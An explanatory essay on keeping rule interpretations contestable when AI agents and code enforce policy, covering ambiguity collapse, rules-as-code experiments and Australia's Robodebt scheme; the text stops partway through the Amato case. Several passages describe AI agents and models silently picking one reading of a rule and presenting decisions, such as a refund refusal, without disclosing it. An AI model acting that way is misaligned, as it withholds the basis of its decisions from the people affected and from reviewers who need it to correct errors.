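# Keeping rule interpretations open to challenge when AI agents enforce organizational policy

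## How a written rule becomes a decision, and what disputing a reading requires

Shops, insurers, online platforms and government agencies increasingly leave the enforcement of their written policies to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions, such as refusing a refund, as well as producing text. To enforce a policy, an agent has to settle what the policy's words mean. A reading is the particular interpretation of a rule's words used to decide a case. The people affected by the decision rarely see the reading, so they rarely get a chance to dispute it.

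Suppose a shop accepts returns of "unused" items. A customer tries on a pair of running shoes, walks once around the living room, finds them too tight and asks for a refund. The shop's agent refuses, saying only that the shoes have been used. The customer cannot tell from that reply why the agent considers them used. The agent may have taken a mark on the sole as a sign of outdoor running, in which case proof that the mark was there on delivery would help. Or it may have accepted the customer's account and counted the walk around the living room as use, in which case evidence about the sole would make no difference.

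The customer might be contesting any of four things, and each calls for its own argument.

| Object of dispute | What the customer would argue | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The shoes never left the house | Photographs, delivery records |
| The meaning of the rule | "Unused" means not worn outdoors, rather than never put on | The policy's wording and purpose, earlier decisions |
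| The application of the rule to the facts | Even if "unused" means "without signs of wear", a faint crease is not a sign of wear | Comparison with other returned shoes |
| The validity of the rule | The shop has no right to impose this condition | Consumer law, the contract of sale |

A reviewer who checks only the photographs will never get past the first row.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, open texture and discretion

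Disputes over meaning come from ambiguity, and disputes over application come from vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, since the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, and "tall" as an example of a vague one, since no particular height makes a person tall. Many words are both. After the shop has decided that "unused" means "without signs of wear", somebody still has to judge whether the crease is a sign of wear. When the text reasonably supports more than one reading, selecting one is an interpretive choice.

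Open texture is the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the possibility that a well-understood word will meet a case nobody foresaw. H.L.A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory, where the usual illustration is his rule banning vehicles from a park. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, where judges decide more or less as a legislator would. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. If a group of patriots mounted a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, he argued, nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban is for. Schauer thinks another of Fuller's examples makes the point better. A passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off in a station that forbids sleeping,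 under a rule aimed at people who might otherwise live there. The rule's wording clearly covers the passenger, but the result is a poor one, and an official has to decide whether to follow the wording anyway.

Return policies raise both kinds of problem. Shoes worn indoors fall in the penumbra of "unused". A lamp that the buyer plugged in once and found dead is used in the ordinary sense, but refusing the return serves little purpose if the condition exists so that the shop can resell goods as new. The customer has something to contest both on Fuller's view, that the customer and the shop read the rule differently, and on Schauer's, that the wording is clear and they disagree about whether to follow it.

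Discretion is the freedom a rule or job gives someone to choose among permissible outcomes. A clause that lets staff accept late returns "at our discretion" grants it explicitly. Someone who chooses between interpretations of a rule has much the same freedom, even though the rule doesn't state it. Schauer defends the idea that precise language can bind officials, but he does not defend the kind of formalism that "treats choice as compulsion," in which a decision-maker who had real alternatives writes as though the text left none.

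### Where somebody chooses the reading

The drafter makes the first choice by writing "unused" rather than "sealed" or "resalable", and may leave the word vague on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that diplomats do this so that states with divergent interests can sign the same clause. The prospect of automation pushes drafters toward more precise wording. Much of the present worry that programmers make policy comes from *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron. She reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

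The organization then issues internal guidance, such as a manual, a training note or a manager's message saying that opened packaging counts as use. This guidance makes one possible reading of the rule the organization's standard reading, usually out of the customer's sight. Writing more guidance does not necessarily remove the choice between readings. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other officials who deal with the public face to face, describes welfare regulations so voluminous, contradictory and changeable that staff could enforce them only selectively.

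Then someone has to turn the rule into steps that a person or machine can carry out. Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules at this point, without meaning to make policy. One of her examples is a federal rule that limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In Florida in 2005, relatives could not apply for benefits on a child's behalf because the online application's menu had no option for them. This violated state law, but caseworkers could not override the menu because there was no other way to apply.

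Citron's main evidence comes from Colorado, where code writers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that no law authorized. Like the shoe buyer, people who received a wrong decision could not readily tell whether it came from a mistranslated rule or a mistaken fact. The Colorado rules that Citron describes contradicted federal or state law, so they were errors rather than choices among defensible readings. They show that coding can alter a rule without anyone noticing, but they don't show how often coders pick one legitimate reading over another. Those choices are harder to detect because no statute contradicts the result.

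A prompt, the written instructions that a developer gives a language model, again changes where a policy's wording is interpreted. A programmer writing conventional code must replace "unused" in a return policy with something a machine can compute, such as whether the seal is intact. That test stays in the code, where an auditor could in principle find it. The developer of an AI agent can instead paste in the policy as it stands, leaving the model to interpret "unused" afresh for each customer. The same policy may then yield different outcomes, and a benchmark for retail service agents has made this inconsistency measurable.

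### Ambiguity collapse, and the objection that people do it too

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this last step ambiguity collapse when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and so bypasses the deliberation and dispute through which people ordinarily work out what such terms mean. They use "ambiguous" broadly, to include vague terms, but leave aside words that have only one correct sense in context. They accept that a model must often pick a meaning to be useful, but are concerned about what picking one can destroy. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a classic borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model hides that it was borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a related harm normative smuggling, in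 which a value judgment reaches the user looking like the neutral meaning of the word, which is Schauer's complaint about choice presented as compulsion applied to software.

Researchers have found that models often disagree when they apply open-ended principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it might be worse if every model gave the same answer, because that would create the illusion that only one reading was ever available.

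The obvious objection is that officials have always interpreted rules without saying so. Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of front-line workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In his book, prison guards file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", and the guard decides what counts as a dirty look. Clients who object risk antagonizing the person whose help they need. Lipsky did not expect more rules to solve this, because some situations are too complicated for set procedures and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality.

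Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models differ from human interpreters in scale, in users' tendency to take their outputs as final answers, and in the absence of procedure. They call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic" and argue for these differences without testing them.

The point about scale is the easiest to accept. Models are cheap and always available, so people send many questions through the same few systems, and any tendency in how a system interprets rules recurs across its answers. It is less clear whether this is worse than the situation Lipsky described, in which individual clerks interpret the rules. A bad reading in one agent's instructions can be corrected in one place if someone discovers it, whereas one spread across hundreds of clerks is hard even to find.

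The authors are tentative about whether an AI's answer seems more final than a person's, writing that people are "perhaps more likely" to treat a human answer as an input to their own thinking. They cite research in which a conversational format made ChatGPT's answers seem more credible, but that research concerns people looking for information. A customer who has just been refused a refund by an AI agent is in a different position, and a refusal from a human clerk also sounds final.

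The paper's claim about procedure matters most for contestability but has the least support. The paper contrasts language models with institutions that interpret rules through recognizable procedures, such as courts' interpretive canons and clinical guidelines, with traceable reasoning and identifiable authors. This compares the models with human institutions at their best. Lipsky's prison guard, for example, has no interpretive canon for deciding what counts as insolence. Citron notes that front-line staff produce welfare policies that never went through rulemaking, and that software may then automate those policies. But she does document a lack of procedure in older automated systems. Benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and law behind each decision, so a reviewer could not trace how it was reached. The same gap is plausible for agents built on language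 models but remains to be shown case by case.

### What a challenge to a reading needs

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to dispute a decision with someone who can change it. Some scholars define it narrowly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to a layperson's ability to change an unfavorable decision already made. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse, in which the person accepts the decision as correct but still wants a different outcome. A customer who asks what condition the shoes would have to be in to qualify is seeking recourse, while one who tells the shop that it has misread its own policy is contesting the decision. Other scholars define contestability more broadly. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reviews work by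 Marco Almada, who would let people challenge design choices before a system has decided anything.

The tight definition suits factual errors better than readings, because a reading affects everyone the agent applies it to, and reversing one refusal doesn't change the reading. A challenge to a reading therefore needs five things: notice, a statement of the reading, a plausible alternative, a forum with the power to overturn the reading, and a way for one ruling to correct it for everyone. Each case that follows can be checked for these five things.

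Notice has two parts, and a person can receive one without the other. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* sets out Lyons and colleagues' model of a contestation procedure, which separates notifying a person of the decision from notifying them that they may contest it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents recommendations from a workshop on government AI, treats understandable notice as a prerequisite for everything else. The US Constitution's Due Process Clause requires notice for a wide range of government decisions, but it doesn't entitle the shoe buyer to notice because the shop is a private business.

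A statement of reasons tells a person the decision, the rule behind it and the grounds. A notice that says only that a customer's shoes are "not unused" gives the rule but not how it was interpreted. "We count shoes as used once anyone has worn them, indoors or out" would give the customer a reading to dispute. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, would also ask for the sources and value commitments behind the reading, the defensible alternatives, and a trail back to the supporting passages. Without these, Razeghi argues, readers cannot assess what an output commits them to. The argument is conceptual, with no new data.

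The customer also needs a plausible alternative reading, one that the rule's words, purpose or past use reasonably support. Without one, the complaint is about the rule's validity or about the facts. The process must also let the customer raise that alternative. Under the Lawfare recommendations, for example, applicants for a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity" should be able to prove necessity with factors the automated process leaves out, as long as those factors bear on the legal standard.

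*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for disputes to be heard by impartial reviewers who have guaranteed access to the record and whose jurisdiction does not depend on the provider's goodwill. Citron argues that even a proper hearing may never examine the disputed reading, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right and expert testimony that might persuade them otherwise is expensive. A court would probably not require such testimony under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 Supreme Court decision that has courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. The full cost of deciphering a system arises in one person's case, while the benefit builds up across the many later decisions that a correction would put right.

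Those later decisions are the reason for the fifth requirement. A general correction changes the reading used for everyone, not just one person's outcome. Lyons and colleagues' procedure ends with the review of the individual decision, while *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also asks for visible pathways from decisions to policy change. According to Lawfare, a single challenge can uncover systemic errors, but those errors must still be fixed. The Denver Post reported on Colorado's unlawful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, and the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. While such fixes were pending, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors.

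## Encoding the Australian Copyright Act: the dispute over rules as code

A coder's choice between legitimate readings, unlike Colorado's coding errors, is easy to miss unless someone else encodes the same text. In late 2020 a team in Australia had three people each encode the same parts of the country's Copyright Act 1968. The experiment belongs to a movement called rules as code, whose supporters publish or draft legal rules in a form computers can execute.

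### Three coders and one statute

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants encode the same provisions, with up to seven and a half hours of coding time in each of two weeks. In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, which allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on names for the key legal terms, then encoded the provisions that set out what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers told them to encode only the statute, not case law.

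The coders used Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. A deontic logic has symbols for obligation, permission, prohibition and exemption. In a defeasible logic, one rule can defeat another, so a coder can write a general rule, add an exception with the opposite conclusion and rank the exception higher. If two rules conflict and the coder has ranked neither above the other, the program draws no conclusion. Coders first define atoms, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "this work is a computer program". They then combine them into if-then rules.

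Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders' work by dividing the number of atoms the coders shared by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 60 atoms and another wrote 40, and ten matched, the similarity would be 20%. The researchers compared rules the same way. As part of a step they call technical coding validation, they then standardized capitalization and verb tenses, dropped words such as "the", and repaired rules that would not run. After this cleaning, they measured similarity again.

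| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, key terms agreed first |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, before cleaning | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, before cleaning | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Even with shared terms and tidied code, well under half of the rules matched. But these figures measure wording more than meaning, since two coders who understood a provision identically but named their atoms differently would score zero. Witt and colleagues do not report running the same disputes through all three programs to see whether the outcomes differed. Some of the improvement may have come from easier text, because the coders worked on different provisions each week.

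Jason Morris, who has encoded legislation with several tools, made a similar complaint in *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about the team's conference presentation. Morris found it unremarkable that people who had just agreed on their terms then used the same terms, and could not tell from the results whether the coders' programs would behave differently from one another. Morris would have told the coders how the rules should behave, but not how to write the code, and then tested each program against those expectations. *Explainability by design* (2025) sets out a similar coding method, which uses test scenarios to check the encoded rules.

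Such tests show only whether code matches a chosen reading. Disagreement between coders is useful evidence of how many readings the text supports. The meeting in the second week made the code more consistent, but it may also have settled some interpretive choices before anyone wrote them down.

### How two sound encodings can diverge

An example from Witt and colleagues shows how a difference in code can become a difference in outcome. Section 31(1)(c) gives copyright owners the exclusive right to commercially rent out certain works reproduced in sound recordings. It covers literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule that made not being a computer program a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right and an overriding exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and the single rule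 simpler.

The two versions protect the same works as long as the user tells the program whether the work is a computer program. If the user doesn't, the general rule grants the right, because it applies unless the work is known to be a computer program. But the single rule doesn't grant it, because in this logic a rule applies only when all of its conditions are known to hold, and one of them is that the work is not a computer program.

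| What the user has told the program | "Not a computer program" as a condition | "Computer program" as an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The work is not a computer program | Right exists | Right exists |
| The work is a computer program | Right not established | No right |
| Nothing either way | Right not established | Right exists |

The words "other than a computer program" do not settle who has to prove what, so a lawyer could defend either version. The choice may matter little for sound recordings, but the shop with the return policy faces it too. The customer has to prove that the shoes are unused if the shop's code makes "unused" a condition of a refund, but the shop has to prove that they are used if the code makes "used" an exception. Neither program contains a mistake, yet a customer with no evidence gets a refund only under the second.

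### What legal interpretation can settle

Witt and colleagues propose a process called legal alignment to bring code closer to the meaning a court would give the text. The coders read a provision, reread it in the context of the whole Act, and consider what Parliament was trying to achieve. If doubt remains, they turn to the courts' canons of interpretation. Then they write the code and test it. The process follows *Project Blue Sky*, a 1998 decision in which Australia's High Court held that context and purpose can displace a provision's literal meaning.

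Alignment can resolve some of the coders' disagreements. Section 40(2) lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" when someone decides whether copying for research or study is fair, including the effect on the market for the work. Two coders wrote these as obligations and one wrote them as plain facts. If a librarian approves a student's copying without considering the market, the obligation version yields a duty to consider it, so a reviewer can see the breach. The plain-fact version instead infers from the decision alone that the librarian did consider the market. Since "shall" normally creates an obligation in Australian law, alignment favors the obligation version.

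Case law can also help coders choose between encodings. One coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another separated research from study. The court in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990) considered the two separately, which supports separating them in code. Separate atoms would also let a person disputing the result see which of the two the program had rejected. Witt and colleagues recommend starting with fine detail for reasons like this. Morris disagrees with the general advice, because detail has drawbacks and the right amount depends on the questions people will ask the program.

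Other problems remain after the whole process. Some terms are vague, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. The coders marked these with an asterisk and a note that a human must interpret them. People who read the code can see the note, but it is in an optional description field and doesn't affect the program's output. Witt and colleagues accept that a sturdier solution is desirable. Some lists in the Act are also open-ended. For example, it lists matters that a court must "include" when deciding whether someone authorized an infringement, so the court may consider others that no coder listed.

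Factual indeterminacy is another problem. Coders can't determine in advance whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged the work it used, because the answer depends on the particular report. They also can't ask a court for guidance beforehand, because Australia's federal courts hear only disputes about an actual right, duty or liability. A doubtful reading can therefore stay in use until someone affected by it brings a case.

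### A statute, a regulator's guide and a company's decision

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which three legally trained coders had to interpret a statute and reconcile it with official guidance, whereas the coders in the copyright experiment had only one text to interpret. The statute, a 2019 Australian law, requires firms that issue financial products to produce a "target market determination", a description of the consumers each product is meant for. Under section 994B(8), it must be "reasonable to conclude" that the product would likely suit those consumers' likely objectives, financial situation and needs.

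The coders could put these words into code, but the result was of little use to a business that wanted to know what "reasonable" and "likely" meant for its own products. The team therefore turned to Regulatory Guide 274, in which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission tells firms to describe a target market using "objective, tangible parameters" and "sufficient granularity". Section 994B(8) contains neither requirement, and under Australian precedent such guidance has no legal effect. Treating the guide as law creates duties that Parliament did not enact, but ignoring it produces code that businesses can't use and that departs from what the regulator expects.

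The coders kept a running table of ambiguities, and they and the academics gathered material on each one. Realta Logic, the company that funded the project, then decided how to resolve each ambiguity, relying largely on regulatory guidance and its own experience of what businesses need. The process that Burdon and colleagues describe has no step at which consumers, whom the law exists to protect, could object to an interpretation.

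Even choices that looked technical could change a firm's duties. For a record-keeping provision, the coders considered writing a single duty to record "the information", defined as several items together, but wrote a separate duty for each item. Under the single duty, a firm that lacked one item would not have had to record the others.

Burdon and colleagues sort interpretive approaches into technological, legal and regulatory "mindsets" and urge coding teams to state which they have used. In a published reply, the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor doubts that the mindsets explain much. He agrees that encoding a provision means interpreting it, and says coders face much the same issues as judges and administrators. He argues that a project therefore has to settle who has authority to interpret, and needs procedures for transparency, validation and change. The running table of ambiguities would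 be a good basis for these procedures if people outside the project could see it.

### The case for an official version

*Cracking the Code*, a 2020 working paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts for the OECD, brought rules as code to wide attention. Its draft proposed that governments issue an authoritative version of their rules in code, so that each company wouldn't have to encode its own interpretation. In New Zealand, supporters of an approach called Better Rules want policy staff, legal drafters and programmers to work on text and code together. The reasoning, as Morris explains in *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, is that encoding a law forces people to spell out what its text leaves implicit, and if they do so during drafting they can still change the text.

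Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter who leads a project on computer-readable legislation in Jersey, makes the same point in an interview with Soni and Adithya (2025), *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*. A drafter who finds a logical error in a bill can correct it before enactment, whereas correcting one in a fifty-year-old Act means persuading politicians to amend it. Code also allows wider testing. Morris observes that a rule with ten yes-or-no factors has 1,024 possible combinations, which a computer can easily test but no lawyer will work through by hand.

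The other argument for rules as code is that the code can be published. Waddington notes that benefits and tax offices everywhere already run their rules in software but don't publish it. If they did, claimants could enter their circumstances into a simpler version and compare the result with the payment they received, and outsiders could check whether the department had represented the law correctly.

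Critics object that code captures only an interpretation of the law. Morris agrees that it does but doesn't see this as a flaw. Lawyers and officials also work from interpretations, and Morris sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

### Who has authority over the meaning

The main philosophical criticism comes from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the project, Diver distinguishes legality from legalism. Under legalism, rules are commands and citizens comply with them. Legality also gives citizens room to interpret a rule, argue about it and contest what it ought to mean in their circumstances. Natural language leaves that room because someone has to interpret the words to apply them, whereas self-executing code acts without further interpretation.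 Diver thinks some uses of rules as code could strengthen legal protection, and sees the greatest danger in the most extreme case, where legislatures enact code as law and machines enforce it.

How much room remains to challenge a coded interpretation depends partly on the code's legal status. In *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), the statutory interpretation scholar Jeffrey Barnes considers three possibilities under Australian law. Authoritative code that stopped courts from deciding what the law means would breach the separation of powers. Code could instead work like the examples that drafters sometimes put into statutes, but a rule prevails over an inconsistent example. Parliament could also hardly be said to have adopted an analysis that its lay members couldn't follow. The third possibility is to use code as an aid to administrators, though Barnes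 thinks calling it "official" would be misleading.

Morris argues that an interpretation of a law can be authoritative without a court's ruling. Governments enforce laws long before any court has considered them, and Morris treats an interpretation as authoritative if people agree on it, with courts stepping in when they don't. Barnes also says that most interpretation happens outside the courts, in government and the legal profession. But agreement is weak evidence that an interpretation is authoritative when the people affected have never seen it. Consumers did not agree to Realta's decisions about section 994B(8) by failing to object to them.

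In the same collection, Louis de Koker uses a tax case to show what can happen when a person relies on an automated statement. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid on time. The office then claimed about A$335,000 in interest, explaining that an official had keyed information into a template and sent the letter without reading it. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court sided with the office. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that nobody had gone through one. If that reasoning extends to other automated outputs, an agency could disown a favorable answer from its own system, and a person who received an unfavorable one might struggle to show that there was a decision to appeal.

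The constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford discusses this mismatch in *Rules as code, the rule of law*, her contribution to a 2025 law-review symposium. In a survey, she and Janina Boughey found tens of government systems in Australia and the United Kingdom that give people individual answers about matters such as tax and benefits. They argue that the public is likely to treat these answers as "the law", although courts give them little if any weight. This is a prediction rather than a measurement of what users believe, but it is plausible because few people will pay a lawyer to check a benefits calculator. Most of the systems carry disclaimers, but these make the answers less helpful because nobody may rely on them.

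Crawford nevertheless cautiously defends rules as code. Legislation is already so long and complicated that most people learn about it through such systems, and legislation that leaves coders fewer choices should make the systems' answers more accurate. Crawford also argues that people need to know the law beforehand, even if they can contest its application afterwards. Someone who never learns that a benefit exists will not apply for it, and so will have no refusal to contest.

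### Whether publication helps a challenger

Code fixes a reading of a statute in advance, as the critics fear, whereas officials and courts interpret a statute case by case. But many agencies and companies already run their rules in software that outsiders can't inspect. Publishing that software would clearly help anyone it affects. A refused applicant could find the step in dispute by changing one answer at a time until the result changed. Publication would also give challengers a statement of the reading and make it easier for them to propose an alternative.

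An applicant who disputes the coded version still has to persuade an official or a court, and a ruling in one case changes the code only if someone rewrites it. According to de Koker, *Cracking the Code* supports allowing appeals against the coded version and changing the code afterward. De Koker also wants agencies to decide in advance who is liable for coding errors and who pays to fix them, because a mistaken reading in a single official version affects everyone who uses it.

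The risk that code will carry unearned authority comes mainly from calling it official, and Waddington's proposal would partly reduce that risk. The text of the law would override the code, and courts would have the final say on what the text means. Drafting offices would publish only a law's logical structure, its "if", "and", "or" and "not", and leave words such as "reasonable" or "vehicle" for people to apply. A bank or department that built a fuller system on this structure would have to disclose the assumptions it added. People would also need a way to challenge those assumptions, but Waddington leaves the design of that process to others.

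A law's structure is often less open to dispute than its vocabulary, as the proposal assumes, but the rental provision in the Copyright Act is a counterexample. Two trained coders disagreed about whether "other than a computer program" states a condition or an exception, which is a question of structure. A published structure would need notes on such choices as well.

### Language models as encoders

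Encoding law by hand takes specialists a long time. Speaking in 2025, Waddington favored using language models to do more of it under human supervision, and warned that without a supervisor nobody could be sure the code was right. A more capable model will make fewer obvious mistakes, but it still has to choose between readings. A model encoding the rental provision could silently treat "computer program" as an exception, and the code would pass every test in which the user supplied all the facts.

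A supervisor could look for such choices by leaving facts out of the tests, or by having several models encode a provision independently and running the same cases through each version. Comparing outcomes would avoid the main weakness of the copyright experiment, which compared wording instead.

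## Robodebt: successful appeals that did not change the system

Many people who appealed against debts from an automated Australian welfare system won because a tribunal rejected the legal interpretation behind the calculation, but the system kept applying that interpretation to everyone else. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It used a fixed formula, not AI, to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for the victims, puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

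### How averaging created a debt

Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, could compare these reports with tax records. But the tax records showed only an employer's total payments for the year.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches by hand. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the appeals tribunal, describes compliance officers picking out the files most likely to involve an overpayment and often asking the employer for details. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of mismatches led to a debt. The other 93% may have included some overpayments, since staff pursued only the likeliest cases, but a mismatch was a reason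 to investigate rather than proof of a debt.

Under Robodebt, a mismatch between averaged and reported income was usually enough to trigger a demand for repayment. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to explain. The department demanded repayment if the person didn't reply or gave an explanation it didn't accept. It usually added a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that the recipient was at fault.

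Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving benefits | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to Centrelink | None required | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$500 | A$500 |
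| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$500 per fortnight, A$6,500 in all |

The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as earnings rise. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It would bill the person A$2,600 plus a fee of A$260, although the correct debt is zero. The tax office's total and the person's reports are both accurate, and the discrepancy comes entirely from the averaging.

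Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Whiteford, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that many benefit recipients don't, particularly students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. An annual average also misrepresents the income of people who claim benefits for part of a year because their work has stopped.

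### Who chose averaging, and who had to disprove it

Officials chose income averaging after government lawyers had objected to it. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In-house lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. Policy staff warned at the same time that debts calculated from averages might be wrong.

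In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need new legislation, and he authorized them to develop it further. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the Cabinet proposal avoided the legal problem by not mentioning averaging, and that it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

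Citron describes Colorado coders who altered rules without meaning to make policy, but Robodebt's designers had a written warning. Averaging was probably never a defensible reading of the Social Security Act, since Kyrou considers it lawful only as a last resort in very rare circumstances. But the department did not have to defend it as a reading, because the system treated the average as evidence of a person's earnings and left the person to disprove it.

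That shift in the burden of proof mattered as much as the arithmetic. In the copyright experiment, the outcome when nobody supplied a missing fact depended on whether a phrase was coded as a condition or an exception. Under Robodebt, a missing fact counted against the recipient. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might have to find payslips from a job that had ended several years earlier. Employers had those records and the department had powers to ask for them, but its staff stopped doing so under Robodebt.

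The letters also made the dispute look like one about facts. Beach says they referred to a difference between the tax office's income figures and Centrelink's, and asked the recipient to confirm or update the information. The person in the example could truthfully confirm earnings of A$13,000 without learning from such a request that the department would spread the money across the whole year, which is the step the person would want to contest.

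### Rulings that stayed private

Recipients could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions at two levels. At the first level, hearings were private, the department did not take part, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then seek a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

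According to Kyrou, first-level members questioned averaging as proof of a debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114. In some of the 431, they held that averaging was unlawful, while in others they found only that the department had not shown its figures to be accurate. In a 2023 University of Sydney article, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, gives a lower count of 220 rulings that invalidated Robodebts. On Kyrou's figures, members doubted averaging in about four in five of the decisions that addressed it, but those roughly 545 decisions amount to only about one for every 800 people with a Robodebt.

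Carney made one of the rulings in March 2017. Before deciding, Carney ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. Its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside, holding that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law.

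The department's lawyers concluded they had no grounds to challenge the ruling. They reached the same view of other adverse decisions, and the department never sought a second review of any of them. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one such challenge warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. According to the Goulburn Post, Carney said the department had usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy.

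The department reasoned that it could keep averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected it. First-level rulings did not bind other members, and an agency may reasonably want a more authoritative answer before it abandons a national program. But the obvious way to get one was to seek a second review. By accepting each defeat instead, the department left the question unresolved and kept the rulings out of public view. In an Austaxpolicy article, Carney could identify only one robodebt case that had reached the second level. A recipient had brought it after Centrelink had already accepted that it must obtain actual fortnightly figures, so the case did not test averaging.

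Each successful appeal therefore corrected only that recipient's case. The department did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although Kyrou says its duty to litigate fairly required it to. Officials also did not tell the department's secretary about the adverse rulings, even though the secretary was legally required to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The next recipient to appeal had to work out the same argument alone and make it to a tribunal member who might never have heard it.

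The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a wider remit than the tribunal and was better placed to secure a general correction. In January 2017, after a wave of public criticism, the department paused the system to make improvements, and the Ombudsman began investigating the scheme as a whole. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the legislation, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who depended on that department for an honest account of its legal advice.

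### The case that ended averaging

Deanna Amato, a local government employee in her thirties, brought the case that finally forced a concession. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink sent letters about an alleged debt to an old address. When it heard nothing back, it raised a debt of A$2,754, added the penalty fee and seized Amato's tax refund. Amato did not know the debt existed, so she had no chance to dispute it.

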